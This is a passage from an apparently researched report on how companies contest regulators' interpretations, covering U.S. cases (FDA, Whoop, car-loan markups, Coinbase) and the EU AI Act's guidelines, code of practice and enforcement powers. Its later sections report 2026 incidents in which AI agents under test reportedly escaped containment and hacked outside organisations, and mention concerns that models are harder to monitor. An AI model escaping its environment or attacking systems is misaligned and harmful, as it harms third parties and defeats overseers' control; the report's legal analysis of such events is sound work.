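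Hospitals that had removed everything early lost useful information. The head of Hedy & Hopp compared their position to the early 2000s, when hospitals paid for advertising without knowing whether it worked. HIPAA turned out not to require some of these removals. They still helped a hospital if they kept it out of a class action, and they gave patients more privacy in the meantime.

### The FDA's guidance on medical software

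The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) revised its interpretation of a software exemption without losing in court. The agency regulates medical devices, which can include software, but in 2016 Congress exempted some programs that help doctors make decisions. To qualify, a program must, among other conditions, support a professional's judgement and let that person independently review the reasons for its recommendations.

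In September 2022 the FDA published final guidance that interpreted this exemption narrowly. A program would generally need to follow the rules for devices if it gave one specific recommendation instead of a list of options, calculated a patient's risk of a particular disease, or supported urgent decisions. The FDA was worried about automation bias, people's tendency to accept a computer's suggestion without checking it. Under this reading, software that warned nurses of possible sepsis was a medical device.

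In February 2023 an industry group, the Clinical Decision Support Coalition, petitioned the FDA to withdraw the guidance. It argued that the agency had added conditions that Congress never wrote, such as the one on urgency. The law's text supports this, since it does not mention urgent decisions. But Congress did require that professionals be able to review the reasons for a recommendation, and a nurse with two minutes to act may not have time. The FDA could fairly consider urgency when deciding whether a professional is able to review those reasons.

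Filing a petition does not by itself count as openly contesting the FDA's interpretation, and the public record does not show how many companies kept selling the disputed software without FDA review.

On 6 January 2026 the FDA replaced the guidance. According to JD Supra's *“Deregulation” on the Menu*, the FDA removed automation bias and urgency from its discussion of whether a program merely supports a professional's decision. Mondaq's *FDA Issues Key Guidance Updates for Digital Health and Wellness* reported that the agency also said it would not enforce the device rules against certain prediction software, including some programs that give a single recommendation because only one option makes clinical sense. The law had not changed, and no court had decided whether the coalition was right.

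A company that redesigned its program in 2023 to show three options instead of one may have wasted the effort. One that had taken its software through FDA review was better off, because it could still advertise the product for medical uses that the exemption does not cover.

### Whoop and blood pressure

The same day, the FDA also revised its guidance on wellness products, which was directly relevant to an open dispute with Whoop, a maker of fitness bands. Whoop's Blood Pressure Insights feature estimates users' blood pressure each morning from their heart rate and blood flow during sleep. Users first calibrate it with an ordinary blood pressure cuff.

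The FDA met Whoop twice in May 2025 and told the company that the feature was a medical device and needed authorisation. Whoop disagreed and said it would keep offering the feature. On 14 July, the agency threatened seizure, an injunction and fines in its *Warning Letter* (2025). Such a letter is not binding, because the agency must take further steps before it can force a company to stop.

Whoop argued that it did not intend the feature for diagnosing or treating disease, and that Congress had exempted software that encourages a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to disease. The FDA replied that a blood pressure reading is "inherently associated" with diagnosing high or low blood pressure, whatever disclaimers a company adds. It pointed out that Whoop displayed the reading on a coloured gauge with a target range, and that some people were already using it to monitor their hypertension. The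 agency also feared that a falsely low reading could lead someone with dangerously high blood pressure not to seek treatment.

Whoop could respond that many wellness measurements have some connection to disease. A high resting heart rate may indicate illness, but people also track it to monitor their fitness. Gonzalez, Petrikovsky and Newberger (2025) called the FDA's approach aggressive in *Blood Pressure Rising*. However, Whoop had damaged its argument by advertising "medical-grade" insights and selling a band called the MG, short for medical grade. Uber's publicity had similarly weakened its case against the DMV.

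In August 2025 Whoop publicly refused to disable its blood pressure tool, according to Bloomberg Law's *Whoop Refuses to Pull Blood Pressure Tool After FDA Warning* (2025). It kept the tool running during continued talks with the FDA.

### What the wellness revision changed

Before January 2026 the FDA's position was that blood pressure products were devices and could not qualify as wellness products. Covington's *FDA Issues Revised Guidance on General Wellness Products* (2026) described the revision as a departure from that position. A product that estimates blood pressure can now qualify if it meets certain conditions, which Honigman's *FDA’s Recent Updates to General Wellness and Clinical Decision Support Policies* and RAPS's *FDA relaxes oversight of general wellness devices* set out:

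- It uses a sensor that does not enter the body.
- The company intends the reading only for wellness, not for screening, diagnosing, monitoring or managing a disease.
- The product does not prompt a user to take a particular medical step.
- The company has validated any values that resemble those used in clinics.
- The product does not replace one that the FDA has authorised.

Whoop's original feature did not automatically become acceptable. The FDA kept the warning open for another five months before sending its *Closeout Letter* (2026) on 17 June. It based its decision on Whoop's changes to the product and its labelling, and on the new guidance. The agency did not specify the changes, and it limited its decision to the feature "as modified".

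The FDA said only that it did not intend to enforce the device requirements. It did not concede that Whoop had been right about the law. Under the wellness policy, the agency generally does not examine whether a low-risk product is legally a device. A future commissioner could change that policy, and Whoop would have no court ruling to rely on.

Whoop therefore outlasted the FDA's interpretation, but it had to compromise. Its chief executive, Will Ahmed, later wrote that many experts had advised removing the feature as "the only path forward" (quoted in SGB Media's *Whoop Gets a Win for BPI Feature*). A company that followed this advice would have lost almost a year of sales of a feature it could have kept with modifications. Companies that had already obtained clearance for their blood pressure devices faced a new competitor that had not done the same work, although they could still market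 their devices to people with hypertension.

### Did Whoop's refusal cause the revision?

The FDA probably had the dispute with Whoop in mind when it revised the guidance, less than six months after the warning letter. One of the new examples, described by Covington, is a product that shows blood pressure alongside sleep data and pulse rate without mentioning a disease. This closely resembles what Whoop wanted to sell.

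But the agency had other reasons to change its policy. FDA Commissioner Martin Makary said the revisions would "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation". National Law Review linked them to the Trump administration's promise to deregulate AI. In June 2025, before the warning letter, Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. had told Congress he wanted all Americans to use wearable devices. The day it issued the revisions, the FDA also relaxed its guidance on decision software, which had nothing to do with Whoop.

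The FDA published both revisions without first asking for comments, which Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, considered unusual for changes of this size. King & Spalding's *FDA Updates General Wellness and Clinical Decision Support Guidance Documents* (2026) noted that people could still comment afterwards. Because the FDA didn't consult first, there is no public record of it weighing Whoop's arguments or the coalition's. Whoop's refusal probably influenced the blood pressure example, but the broader relaxation might well have happened anyway. The evidence that the 2023 petition influenced the software guidance is weaker, because the guidance came nearly three years later, after a change of administration.

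### Car loans and the Ally settlement

American car buyers often borrow through the dealer. The lender quotes the dealer a minimum interest rate, and the dealer may add a markup and keep much of the extra interest. On a $25,000 loan over five years, raising the rate from 5% to 6% costs the buyer about $690. Two buyers with equally good credit can pay different rates because one dealer, or one salesperson, chose a higher markup.

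The Equal Credit Opportunity Act prohibits discrimination in lending. In a March 2013 bulletin, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau took the view that a lender could break this law by letting dealers choose markups if minority borrowers paid more as a result, even if nobody intended to discriminate.

Lenders objected that dealers, not lenders, chose the markups. They also pointed out that Congress had denied the bureau authority over most car dealers, and accused it of regulating dealers indirectly. Car lenders generally could not record a borrower's race, so the bureau estimated it from surnames and addresses, and the industry argued that this method exaggerated the differences.

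Ally Financial, one of the largest car lenders, settled with the bureau and the Justice Department in December 2013. Without admitting wrongdoing, it agreed to pay $80 million in compensation and an $18 million penalty. Ally was also waiting for the Federal Reserve to approve a change of legal status that it needed to keep some of its businesses. Republican staff in the House of Representatives later accused the bureau of exploiting Ally's need for that approval. The risk of losing the approval raised *S*, which in the formula for open contest is the harm to a company's other dealings with regulators. That risk may have mattered more to Ally than the penalty.

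The settlement let Ally keep markups if it monitored the differences between groups of borrowers and compensated those who paid too much. The lending arms of Honda and Toyota went further in their 2015 and 2016 settlements, capping markups at 1.25 percentage points or less.

### How Congress cancelled the bulletin

In December 2017 the Government Accountability Office concluded that the bulletin was a "rule" under the Congressional Review Act. It had reached the same conclusion about the leveraged lending guidance two months earlier. Congress normally has a limited period to overturn a new rule by the act's fast procedure, but that period had not begun because the bureau had never submitted the bulletin to Congress.

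The Senate voted 51 to 47 in April 2018 for a resolution cancelling the bulletin, and the House passed it 234 to 175 in May. President Trump signed it on 21 May. Congress had never before used the Congressional Review Act to cancel guidance. The resolution also prevents the bureau from issuing substantially the same rule again unless Congress passes a new law allowing it.

Congress did not change the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, however, so a borrower or the Justice Department could still argue that a lender's markup policy was discriminatory. A court would have to decide the question without the bulletin. No court ruled on whether the bureau had been right, because the main lenders had settled.

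Although the lenders as a group outlasted the bureau, Ally paid $98 million under an interpretation that Congress cancelled less than five years later, and it did not get the money back. A lender that kept its markups and avoided investigation paid nothing. Borrowers in the dispute received compensation only from the early settlements.

### Coinbase and the SEC's framework

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) dropped its lawsuit against Coinbase, the largest American crypto exchange, ending their dispute over which crypto assets are securities. A platform that trades securities generally has to register with the SEC and follow rules designed to protect investors.

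The main test for whether an arrangement is a security comes from *SEC v. W.J. Howey Co.*, a 1946 Supreme Court case. An arrangement is an "investment contract", and therefore a security, if people invest money in a common enterprise and expect profits from the efforts of others. In April 2019, SEC staff published a framework for applying this test to crypto assets. It listed dozens of factors, such as whether buyers depend on a particular team to develop the network. The staff stressed that the framework was not a rule and that the commissioners had neither approved nor disapproved it.

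At first, Coinbase could present its choices as an application of the factors in the regulator's own framework, as a bank could under the vague lending guidance. In September 2019 it helped to found the Crypto Rating Council, which scored assets from 1 to 5 by how closely they resembled securities. As the SEC became stricter, Coinbase began to disagree openly. It insisted that it did not list securities, and in July 2022 it formally asked the SEC to write new rules for crypto.

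The SEC sued Coinbase in June 2023, accusing it of running an unregistered exchange, broker and clearing agency. The SEC also challenged the company's staking programme, which paid customers who committed their crypto assets to help run a network.

Coinbase argued that someone who buys an asset from a stranger on an exchange has no contract with the people who created it, so there is no investment contract. It also complained that the SEC had allowed it to sell shares to the public in 2021 with full knowledge of its business. The second argument is weaker, because the SEC reviews whether a company has disclosed enough to investors, not whether everything it does is legal.

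Judges disagreed about the first argument. In July 2023 a New York judge held that the crypto company Ripple's sales to anonymous buyers on exchanges were not investment contracts. In March 2024 another New York judge, Katherine Polk Failla, allowed most of the case against Coinbase to proceed. In January 2025 she let Coinbase take the question to an appeals court before trial because it was important and disputed.

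On 27 February 2025, about five weeks after President Trump took office, the SEC agreed to dismiss its case against Coinbase with no penalty. The commission said the dismissal would help it reform its approach to crypto and did not reflect any view of the merits. The appeals court never answered the question before it, so whether Coinbase was right in law remained open.

Coinbase had tried to bring about the political change by giving tens of millions of dollars to Fairshake, a political committee that supported crypto-friendly candidates in the 2024 elections. This resembles the "regulatory entrepreneurship" that Pollman and Barry described. Coinbase's chief executive, Brian Armstrong, put the legal costs of the case at about $50 million, which is less than three days of the company's 2024 revenue of about $6.6 billion. Only part of that revenue came from the disputed activities.

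Companies that gave in earlier did worse. Kraken, a rival exchange, paid $30 million in February 2023 and closed its staking programme to American customers, while Coinbase continued its own in most states. Kraken resumed staking in most of the country in January 2025, after losing almost two years of that business. The trading app Robinhood stopped supporting three assets in June 2023 after the SEC named them in its lawsuits. It restored two in November 2024, shortly after the election.

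### How a possible change of policy affects the decision

The formula for open contest assumes that the regulator keeps its interpretation. Suppose instead that there is a chance *a* that the regulator abandons it before any binding act. The company then faces the fine and redress only if this does not happen, so its expected cost becomes

**(1 − a) × q × w × (F + R) + S**

The hypothetical company that earns €20 million a month from a disputed practice faced an expected fine of €168 million. If it sees a 40% chance that an election will end the dispute without a fine, the expected fine falls to about €101 million. The company then earns enough from the practice to cover the expected fine in about five months instead of 8.4.

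If the regulator abandons the interpretation after four years, a company that complied at once has given up €960 million that its competitors may have earned. This risk makes early compliance less attractive even to companies that think the regulator is right, particularly when control of the agency may soon change.

Companies are not always better off waiting. Complying early is worth most when it protects a company from someone other than the regulator. Hospitals that removed trackers, for example, reduced their exposure to patients' lawsuits. Early compliance can also let a company do more, since one with FDA clearance can make medical claims that Whoop cannot.

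### How long the five disputes took

The second column gives the time until the regulator lost or gave up its interpretation, at least in part. The figures start from the first tracker bulletin, the 2022 software guidance, Whoop's warning letter, the car loan bulletin and the SEC staff's framework.

| | Time to binding act | Time to changed conduct |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital trackers | None apparent that applied the disputed reading | About 19 months, to the Texas ruling |
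| Medical decision software | None apparent | About 39 months, to the partial revision |
| Whoop | None | About 11 months, to the closeout letter for the modified feature |
| Car loans | About 9 months, to the Ally settlement | About 62 months, to the disapproval by Congress |
| Coinbase | None against Coinbase | About 71 months, to the dismissal |

The Texas judgment bound the department, but it does not count as a binding act here because it rejected the interpretation instead of applying it. Whoop's figure would be about six months if counted only to the revised guidance, and about 13 months if counted from its first meeting with the FDA to the closeout letter. The Coinbase lawsuit took up only the last 21 months of the dispute. The SEC's settlement with Kraken bound only Kraken.

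## The EU AI Act: guidelines, the code of practice and the first disputes

Disputes over the EU's AI Act have barely begun. The European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules on the most capable AI models only since 2 August 2026, and by early December it had announced no binding decision under them against any company. But lawyers already disagree with the Commission about whether the Act covers a model that causes harm outside the company that is still testing it.

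The AI Act is a binding regulation that entered into force in August 2024 and applies in stages. It bans a few practices, sets detailed duties for "high-risk" uses such as recruitment, and requires companies to label some AI-generated content. Separate rules cover general-purpose AI models, which can perform many tasks and are built into products such as chatbots. The Act uses the term "provider" for a company that develops such a model and puts it on the market.

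### What the Act leaves to guidelines

Article 96 requires the Commission to write guidelines on applying the Act. Their subjects include the definition of an AI system, the banned practices, the duties for high-risk systems and the transparency rules, according to the text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). EU member states must take the guidelines into account when they set their rules on penalties.

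The rules on general-purpose models depend on guidelines, starting with the definition. The Act defines these models partly by their "significant generality" but doesn't explain how general a model has to be. In its July 2025 guidelines, the Commission generally counts a model as general-purpose if training took more than 10²³ computing operations and the model can produce language, images or video.

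The Commission also had to decide who is responsible when one company adapts another's model. Under the guidelines, the second company becomes a provider itself if its changes take more than a third of the computing used for the original. Neither this limit nor the 10²³ test appears in the Act, so a company just above either could argue that the Commission had set it too low.

The Act does contain one such number. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has "high impact capabilities" and so may pose a systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm. Providers of these models have extra duties, but a provider may present evidence that its model is an exception.

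It is often hard to tell whether an AI system counts as high-risk. The Act lists sensitive uses, including recruitment, but exempts a system that performs only a narrow procedural task and poses no significant risk. A program that copies details from CVs into a table probably qualifies. If the program also highlights gaps in each applicant's employment, its maker could argue that it still only organises information, while a regulator could reply that it now influences who gets an interview. Article 6 requires the Commission to publish guidelines with practical examples of what is and isn't high-risk.

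The transparency rules raise similar questions. Article 50 requires companies to tell people that they are dealing with an AI system unless this is obvious to a reasonably well-informed person. Companies must also mark AI-generated images, sound, video and text so that software can detect it, unless the AI only helps with standard editing. A tool that brightens a photograph is presumably exempt, but one that also removes a stranger from the background may not be. According to Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, the Commission has published guidelines on these duties and a voluntary code on marking. If the Commission finds the code inadequate, it can adopt binding common rules instead.

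### Why only the Court of Justice can settle these questions

The Court of Justice has the final word on the Act, as on all EU law. A company that follows every guideline can therefore still lose if the Court reads the Act more strictly than the Commission does. It can also win after ignoring a guideline if the Court disagrees with the Commission's interpretation.

How a dispute reaches the Court of Justice depends on the rule. National authorities enforce most of the duties for high-risk systems and transparency, so a company would normally appeal to a national court, which can refer the question to the Court of Justice. For general-purpose models, Article 88 gives the Commission exclusive power to enforce the rules. A provider would challenge the Commission's decision in the EU's General Court and could then appeal to the Court of Justice on points of law.

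A company usually needs a binding decision before it can contest the Commission's AI guidelines in court. A direct challenge to the guidelines would probably fail, as Meta's case against the European Data Protection Board's opinion did.

### The dates after the 2026 amendment

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act with effect from 27 July 2026. According to its preamble, technical standards for high-risk systems and national arrangements for checking compliance were late, so companies faced a heavier burden than expected. The amendment postponed the high-risk duties but not the enforcement of the rules on general-purpose models.

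| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of new general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's enforcement powers over those models; most transparency duties |
| 2 December 2026 | Bans on AI systems for making non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material; marking duties for generators already on the market in August 2026 |
| 2 August 2027 | Duties for general-purpose models that were on the market before August 2025 |
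| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk uses such as recruitment |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products such as toys and lifts |

Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026) explained that the amendment added the two bans, which had not been in the original Act.

The delay affects how long disputes will last. If the Commission publishes guidelines on high-risk uses well before December 2027, a company that disagrees with them faces no enforcement of the high-risk duties until then. It may also benefit from launching its system before that date, because the Act covers most high-risk systems already on the market by then only if their design later changes significantly. The company could therefore avoid the dispute for years by leaving an old product largely as it is.

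### What signing the code of practice brings

The Act states the duties for general-purpose models briefly. A provider must document how it trained and tested its model, give information to companies that build on it, have a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data. A provider of a model with systemic risk must also evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft.

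Independent experts turned these duties into a code of practice, which the Commission published on 10 July 2025. Its three chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The last chapter concerns only models with systemic risk.

Signing the code is voluntary, and a company that signs can rely on it to demonstrate that it complies with the Act. However, under Articles 53 and 55, only a European harmonised standard, a technical standard that the Commission has requested, creates a legal presumption of compliance. The Commission must also take a signatory's commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine.

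A company that doesn't sign the code has the same legal duties, but it must show the Commission that it meets them by "alternative adequate means". In its July 2025 guidelines, the Commission suggested that such a company compare its own measures with those in the code and explain any gaps. It also warned that these companies might receive more requests for information, because the Commission would know less about what they did.

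In practice, the Commission's AI Office may therefore judge all model providers against the code, whether or not they signed it. Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the EU, has seen the office's first formal requests for information. He says the office expected providers to have signed the code or to be complying with its three chapters in some other way (Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). If the office assesses companies this way, those that refuse to sign avoid making a public promise but are still held to the code's contents.

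### Meta's refusal and xAI's partial signature

Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign the code of practice. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, argued that the code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond what the Act required. Later that month xAI, the company behind Grok, said it would sign only the chapter on safety and security. It said it supported AI safety but considered the copyright provisions an overreach and other parts of the Act and the code harmful to innovation.

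Other companies shared some of these concerns but signed anyway. Google, for instance, warned that the Act and the code could slow the development of AI in Europe. A year later, Tech Policy Press' *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* listed Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. Meta still had not signed, and xAI, which the article calls X, had signed only one chapter. No public enforcement decision against either company appears to have followed by early December 2026.

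Kaplan's complaint has some basis. The code commits signatories, with some exceptions, to having independent outsiders evaluate their riskiest models. Article 55 requires providers to evaluate these models but doesn't specify who must do it. Meta could therefore use its own staff and argue that it had met its legal duty.

Meta's refusal to sign the code is not quite open contest in the sense used here, because signing is voluntary and the public record does not show which of the code's measures Meta leaves out. Meta may follow most of them without signing. The dispute would become concrete only if the Commission told Meta that its alternative means of compliance were inadequate and Meta continued with them anyway. xAI is in a similar position on copyright and transparency, where it too must show that it complies by other means.

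### From a request for information to a fine

The Commission can use several powers against the provider of a general-purpose model, and its AI Office carries out the work.

| Step | Article | What the Commission can do |
|---|---|---|
| Request for information | 91 | Ask for documents and answers by a deadline |
| Evaluation | 92 | Test the model itself or appoint independent experts |
| Request for measures | 93 | Ask the provider to comply or reduce a risk |
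| Restriction or recall | 93 | Ask the provider to limit sales of the model, withdraw it or recall it |
| Fine | 101 | Charge up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Court review | 101 | The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine |

Before most of these steps, the AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the company. A request for information must state its legal basis, its purpose, the information the Commission wants and the deadline. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* explained that if a company does not answer, the Commission can send a further request and then fine it for failing to respond. A misleading or incomplete answer can also lead to a fine.

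The office may evaluate a model if the answers are not enough to judge whether the provider complies, or if the office needs to investigate a systemic risk. It can ask for source code and for access to the model through an API, a connection that lets outside software use the model. A panel of independent scientists can prompt an investigation by sending the office a formal alert.

The power to request measures is more complicated than the table suggests. Article 93 lets the Commission ask a provider to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which set out the basic duties on documentation, copyright and representation in the EU. It doesn't mention Article 55, which covers the extra duties for systemic risk. To ask for measures against such a risk, the Commission must first evaluate the model and find a "serious and substantiated concern". It can still ask the provider to restrict or recall a model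 where "necessary and appropriate", and it can fine a breach of Article 55 without first requesting measures.

A provider that ignores a measure requested under Article 93 can be fined, so the request would probably count as a binding act in the sense used here, despite its name. The Commission can also accept a provider's promises to reduce a systemic risk and make them binding by decision. That would resemble X's undertaking to the Irish High Court over its training data, which changed X's conduct without a ruling on the law.

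Before it imposes a fine, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and hear its reply. A provider with €10 billion of turnover could face a fine of up to €300 million, while one with €100 million could face up to €15 million, or 15% of its turnover. Suppose the invented company earning €20 million a month from a disputed practice has the larger turnover. With a 42% chance that the Commission acts and wins, its expected fine would be at most €126 million, or a little over six months' gain. If the case took longer than that, the fine alone would not deter the company. The possible loss of the whole European market for a model is a much stronger threat.

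### The first requests

Foo reported in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* that the European Commission was talking to the two companies at the end of July 2026, before it could compel them to answer. The Commission's new powers took effect on 2 August, as it announced in *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. It named loss of control and offensive hacking among the risks that the most advanced providers had to address.

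On 24 August the AI Office sent its first formal requests. They were titled "Simple request for information", which Mätzler thought made them sound less significant than they were. Providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55.

Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told Euractiv that some developers of the most advanced models had to explain how they protected the models from theft, how much access they gave outside evaluators and how they monitored use after release. Euractiv reported that more than 30 companies had to explain how they complied with copyright rules, including developers that had not published the required summary of their training data or had ignored informal questions. A Commission spokesman quoted by MLex also put the number at more than 30, across the United States, Europe and Asia, but described the subject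 more broadly as safety, security and training. The figure therefore counts the companies the Commission approached, whether or not it suspected them of unsafe conduct.

In September the Commission confirmed that it had received an incident report about OpenAI and was in close contact with the company, according to The Star's *EU probing OpenAI agents' takeover of German site* (2026). By 9 October the Commission had demanded information from both OpenAI and Anthropic, the news agency dpa-AFX reported in *KI-Angriffe* (2026).

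*‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that, on the same day, Virkkunen told the Act's scientific panel that the first requests had covered, among other things, whether companies ran models in environments the models could not break out of. Both companies had already volunteered documents, but the AI Office considered these insufficient.

The Commission asked for more information in November. According to a report summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), it wanted to know how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor.

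Uuk describes an open letter in which The Future Society, two other organisations and several researchers urged EU leaders to use every available step, from evaluations to fines and removal from the market. They also wanted the EU to build the capacity to check companies' claims, because the most demanding duties depend on what providers report about themselves. The concern is reasonable because a supervisor that relies on written answers knows much less than a bank examiner who can read the loan files.

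### Does the Act cover a model that escapes during testing?

In 2026, AI agents that OpenAI and Anthropic were testing reached the internet and broke into outside organisations' systems. The companies would clearly have had duties under the Act if they had already been selling the models involved in the EU. But Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the Act covers models that escape a testing environment before they go on sale.

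Article 2(8) exempts "any research, testing or development activity" before a company places a model on the market or puts a system into service. Companies must still follow other EU laws when they test, and the exemption doesn't extend to "testing in real world conditions".

The Commission appears to read this exemption narrowly. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), an official who spoke to Euronews anonymously accepted that the Commission would not enforce the Act "in the testing phase", but considered it enforceable if a model escapes and then affects the EU market. The Commission compared the situation to a virus escaping from a laboratory. One of the organisations that the agents broke into operates worldwide, and the incident affected its EU customers.

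This interpretation is much less formal than the others compared here. The Commission has not published it in guidelines, and an anonymous official's comment does not necessarily represent its final view. The Commission could still drop the argument without withdrawing anything.

Barry Scannell, a partner at the Irish law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act very clearly did not apply to development and testing. He thought its drafters had never imagined agents escaping during tests, and called it "a bit of a stretch" to say that an agent's escape meant the company had put it into service.

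### How strong are the two readings?

The Act's wording supports Scannell. To place a model on the market, a company has to supply it for distribution or use in the EU as part of a commercial activity, and an agent that breaks out of a test has not been supplied to anyone. "Putting into service" means supplying a system for its intended purpose, and the agent was presumably not intended to break into another organisation. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market.

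The Act's wording on real-world testing does not help the Commission much either. The Act defines such testing as a temporary trial outside the laboratory that a company runs to collect reliable data and check that its system meets the rules. A company that planned to keep an agent inside a closed environment was not running such a trial, even if the agent ended up in the real world.

The Commission's best argument probably comes from Article 55, which requires providers to assess and reduce systemic risks that may stem from a model's "development" as well as its sale and use. The word "development" would have little effect if the Act covered nothing that happens before a sale. The Act's preamble also calls for providers to take appropriate measures throughout a model's lifecycle, although a preamble cannot override the articles.

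These passages can be reconciled. A company that puts a model on the EU market may have to show that it assessed the risks of developing that model, including the risk that the model would escape. Bloomberg's sources similarly suggested that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research (Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). This claim is more modest than saying that the exemption ends when a model escapes, and the text supports it better. But it may not cover a model that the company never releases in Europe.

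The Commission could also look at models that were already on sale. A company that tests a new version of a released model, or uses a released model in an experiment, would find it harder to rely on an exemption for activity before a model goes on sale. Whether this matters depends on which models were involved and when the companies released them.

Both readings have awkward consequences. Under Scannell's reading, a company could run a very dangerous model internally for years without any duty under the AI Act, although it might break hacking or data protection laws if the model escaped. Under the Commission's reading, a company cannot know in advance whether the Act covers a test, because that depends on whether something goes wrong. The revised American bulletin on hospital trackers had a similar flaw, because its application depended on a visitor's motive, which the hospital could not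 see.

The recent amendment does not resolve the question. The European Parliament and the Council agreed the text in June 2026, before OpenAI disclosed its incident in July, so they had little reason to consider the problem. The fact that they left the exemption unchanged is therefore only weak evidence that they wanted testing to stay outside the Act.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic have said

No source shows either company telling the Commission that the Act does not apply. The Euronews report contained no response from them, according to Bot Mutiny, and neither immediately answered Bloomberg's questions in December. Both replied to the Commission's requests, and a Commission spokesperson told Bloomberg that the Commission was "currently assessing" those replies.

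The dispute is therefore between the Commission and outside lawyers, at least in public. The companies may agree with the Commission, or they may have reserved their legal position in confidential letters. They can also answer questions about testing without conceding that they were obliged to. That would be sensible for a company that wants good relations with the AI Office, because it avoids a dispute over jurisdiction that the company may not need to have.

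OpenAI and Anthropic will also want to release more models in Europe, and the Commission can restrict a model it considers unsafe. A bad relationship with the Commission would therefore do them more harm, which raises *S* in the formula for open contest.

### How the dispute could reach a binding act

According to Stanciuc, the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies that could open in December 2026 or January 2027. Opening an investigation would not itself bind the companies. The Commission would then have to decide whether to evaluate their models, ask for measures or send preliminary findings that could lead to a fine.

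The clearest way to find out whether the exemption applies would be a fine for failing to manage the risks of a model still in testing. The company could argue in court that it was exempt, and the judges would have to interpret the exemption. The Commission took about 13 months to reach its first binding decision against Meta's advertising under the Digital Markets Act. If an AI Act investigation opened in January 2027 and took as long, the decision would come around February 2028. An appeal could easily add several years.

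A company that wanted a quicker ruling could refuse to answer questions about its tests. Article 91 lets the Commission request information it needs to assess compliance, so the company could reply that the exemption left nothing to assess. If the Commission fined it for refusing, a court might have to consider the exemption before any long investigation of the incidents. But this would be an odd choice for companies that have already answered, and a judge might decide only that the Commission was entitled to ask.

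There are several places where the dispute could stall:

- The companies could improve their testing and the Commission could close the matter, or make their promises binding. Either would change conduct without settling what the exemption means.
- The Commission could choose an easier ground, such as poor documentation or weak security for a model already on sale. A court would then have no need to consider testing.
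- The Commission could conclude that Scannell is right and ask legislators to change the exemption. That would take time, but it would give companies a clear rule for future tests.

The power to restrict or recall a model may be the strongest threat in the Act, but it is also poorly suited to this dispute. A model that is still in testing isn't on the market, so the Commission has nothing to recall. Stan (2026) wrote in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the new powers include evaluations before release, but Article 92 doesn't specify how early these can happen. If the exemption covers a test completely, the Commission may have to wait until the company is ready to sell.

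Legal pressure in the United States could change the companies' conduct first. Bot Mutiny also reported that the Federal Trade Commission had demanded documents from both companies, and that a non-profit had sued OpenAI under California's computer crime law. OpenAI called the suit completely without merit. Neither action depends on the meaning of "placing on the market", much as patients could sue hospitals over trackers whatever a court decided about HIPAA.

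### How long the disputes have lasted

The figures for Meta and xAI start from the publication of the code in July 2025. The figures for the testing dispute start from the Euronews report of 14 October 2026, because the Commission has not formally published its interpretation.

| | Time to binding act | Time to changed conduct |
|---|---|---|
| Meta and the code | None after about 17 months | Not established |
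| xAI and two chapters of the code | None after about 17 months | Not established |
| Models in testing | None after less than 2 months | Not established |

The Commission had no power to enforce the rules behind the code for the first 13 of the 17 months. The first two disputes have continued for about four months since it gained that power on 2 August 2026. A late signature would not necessarily mean that Meta or xAI had changed how it developed its models, and either company could change its practices without ever signing.

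## AI rules that rest mainly on guidance

If a company rejects the European Commission's guidelines on the AI Act, the Commission can still fine it for breaking the Act itself. Many governments have published AI guidance with no comparable law behind it. The consequences of rejecting that guidance depend on who issued it, which binding law that body can enforce, and what it can do to a company that refuses.

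Suppose a hospital buys software that ranks patients waiting for surgery, and a privacy regulator and a public research institute both recommend that the hospital test it for bias every year. The regulator can fine the hospital for using patients' data unfairly, while the institute can only publish reports. The hospital can therefore ignore the institute without legal consequences, even if the two recommendations use identical words.

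### Counting AI provisions in twenty jurisdictions

*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examines how much of the world's AI guidance has legal force. It covers the EU and 19 other jurisdictions that have some influence on AI policy but host no developer of the most capable models, which excludes the United States and China.

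The study covered laws, guidance, codes of practice, strategies and proposals. It recorded individual provisions instead of whole documents, since one document can contain both a binding duty and a vague recommendation. It covered provisions on four subjects: assessing large-scale risks, evaluating models, prohibiting certain uses or capabilities, and reporting serious incidents. It also recorded confirmed cases where a jurisdiction had nothing on a subject.

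As of 30 July 2026, 16 of the 20 jurisdictions had provisions on at least three of the four subjects, but only 22% of all provisions were in binding law. No jurisdiction outside the EU legally required developers to evaluate their models. Governments had set up bodies to test models, but almost none could act on their findings. If such a body found that a model could help someone break into a power station, it would have to ask the developer to fix the problem or hope another authority stepped in.

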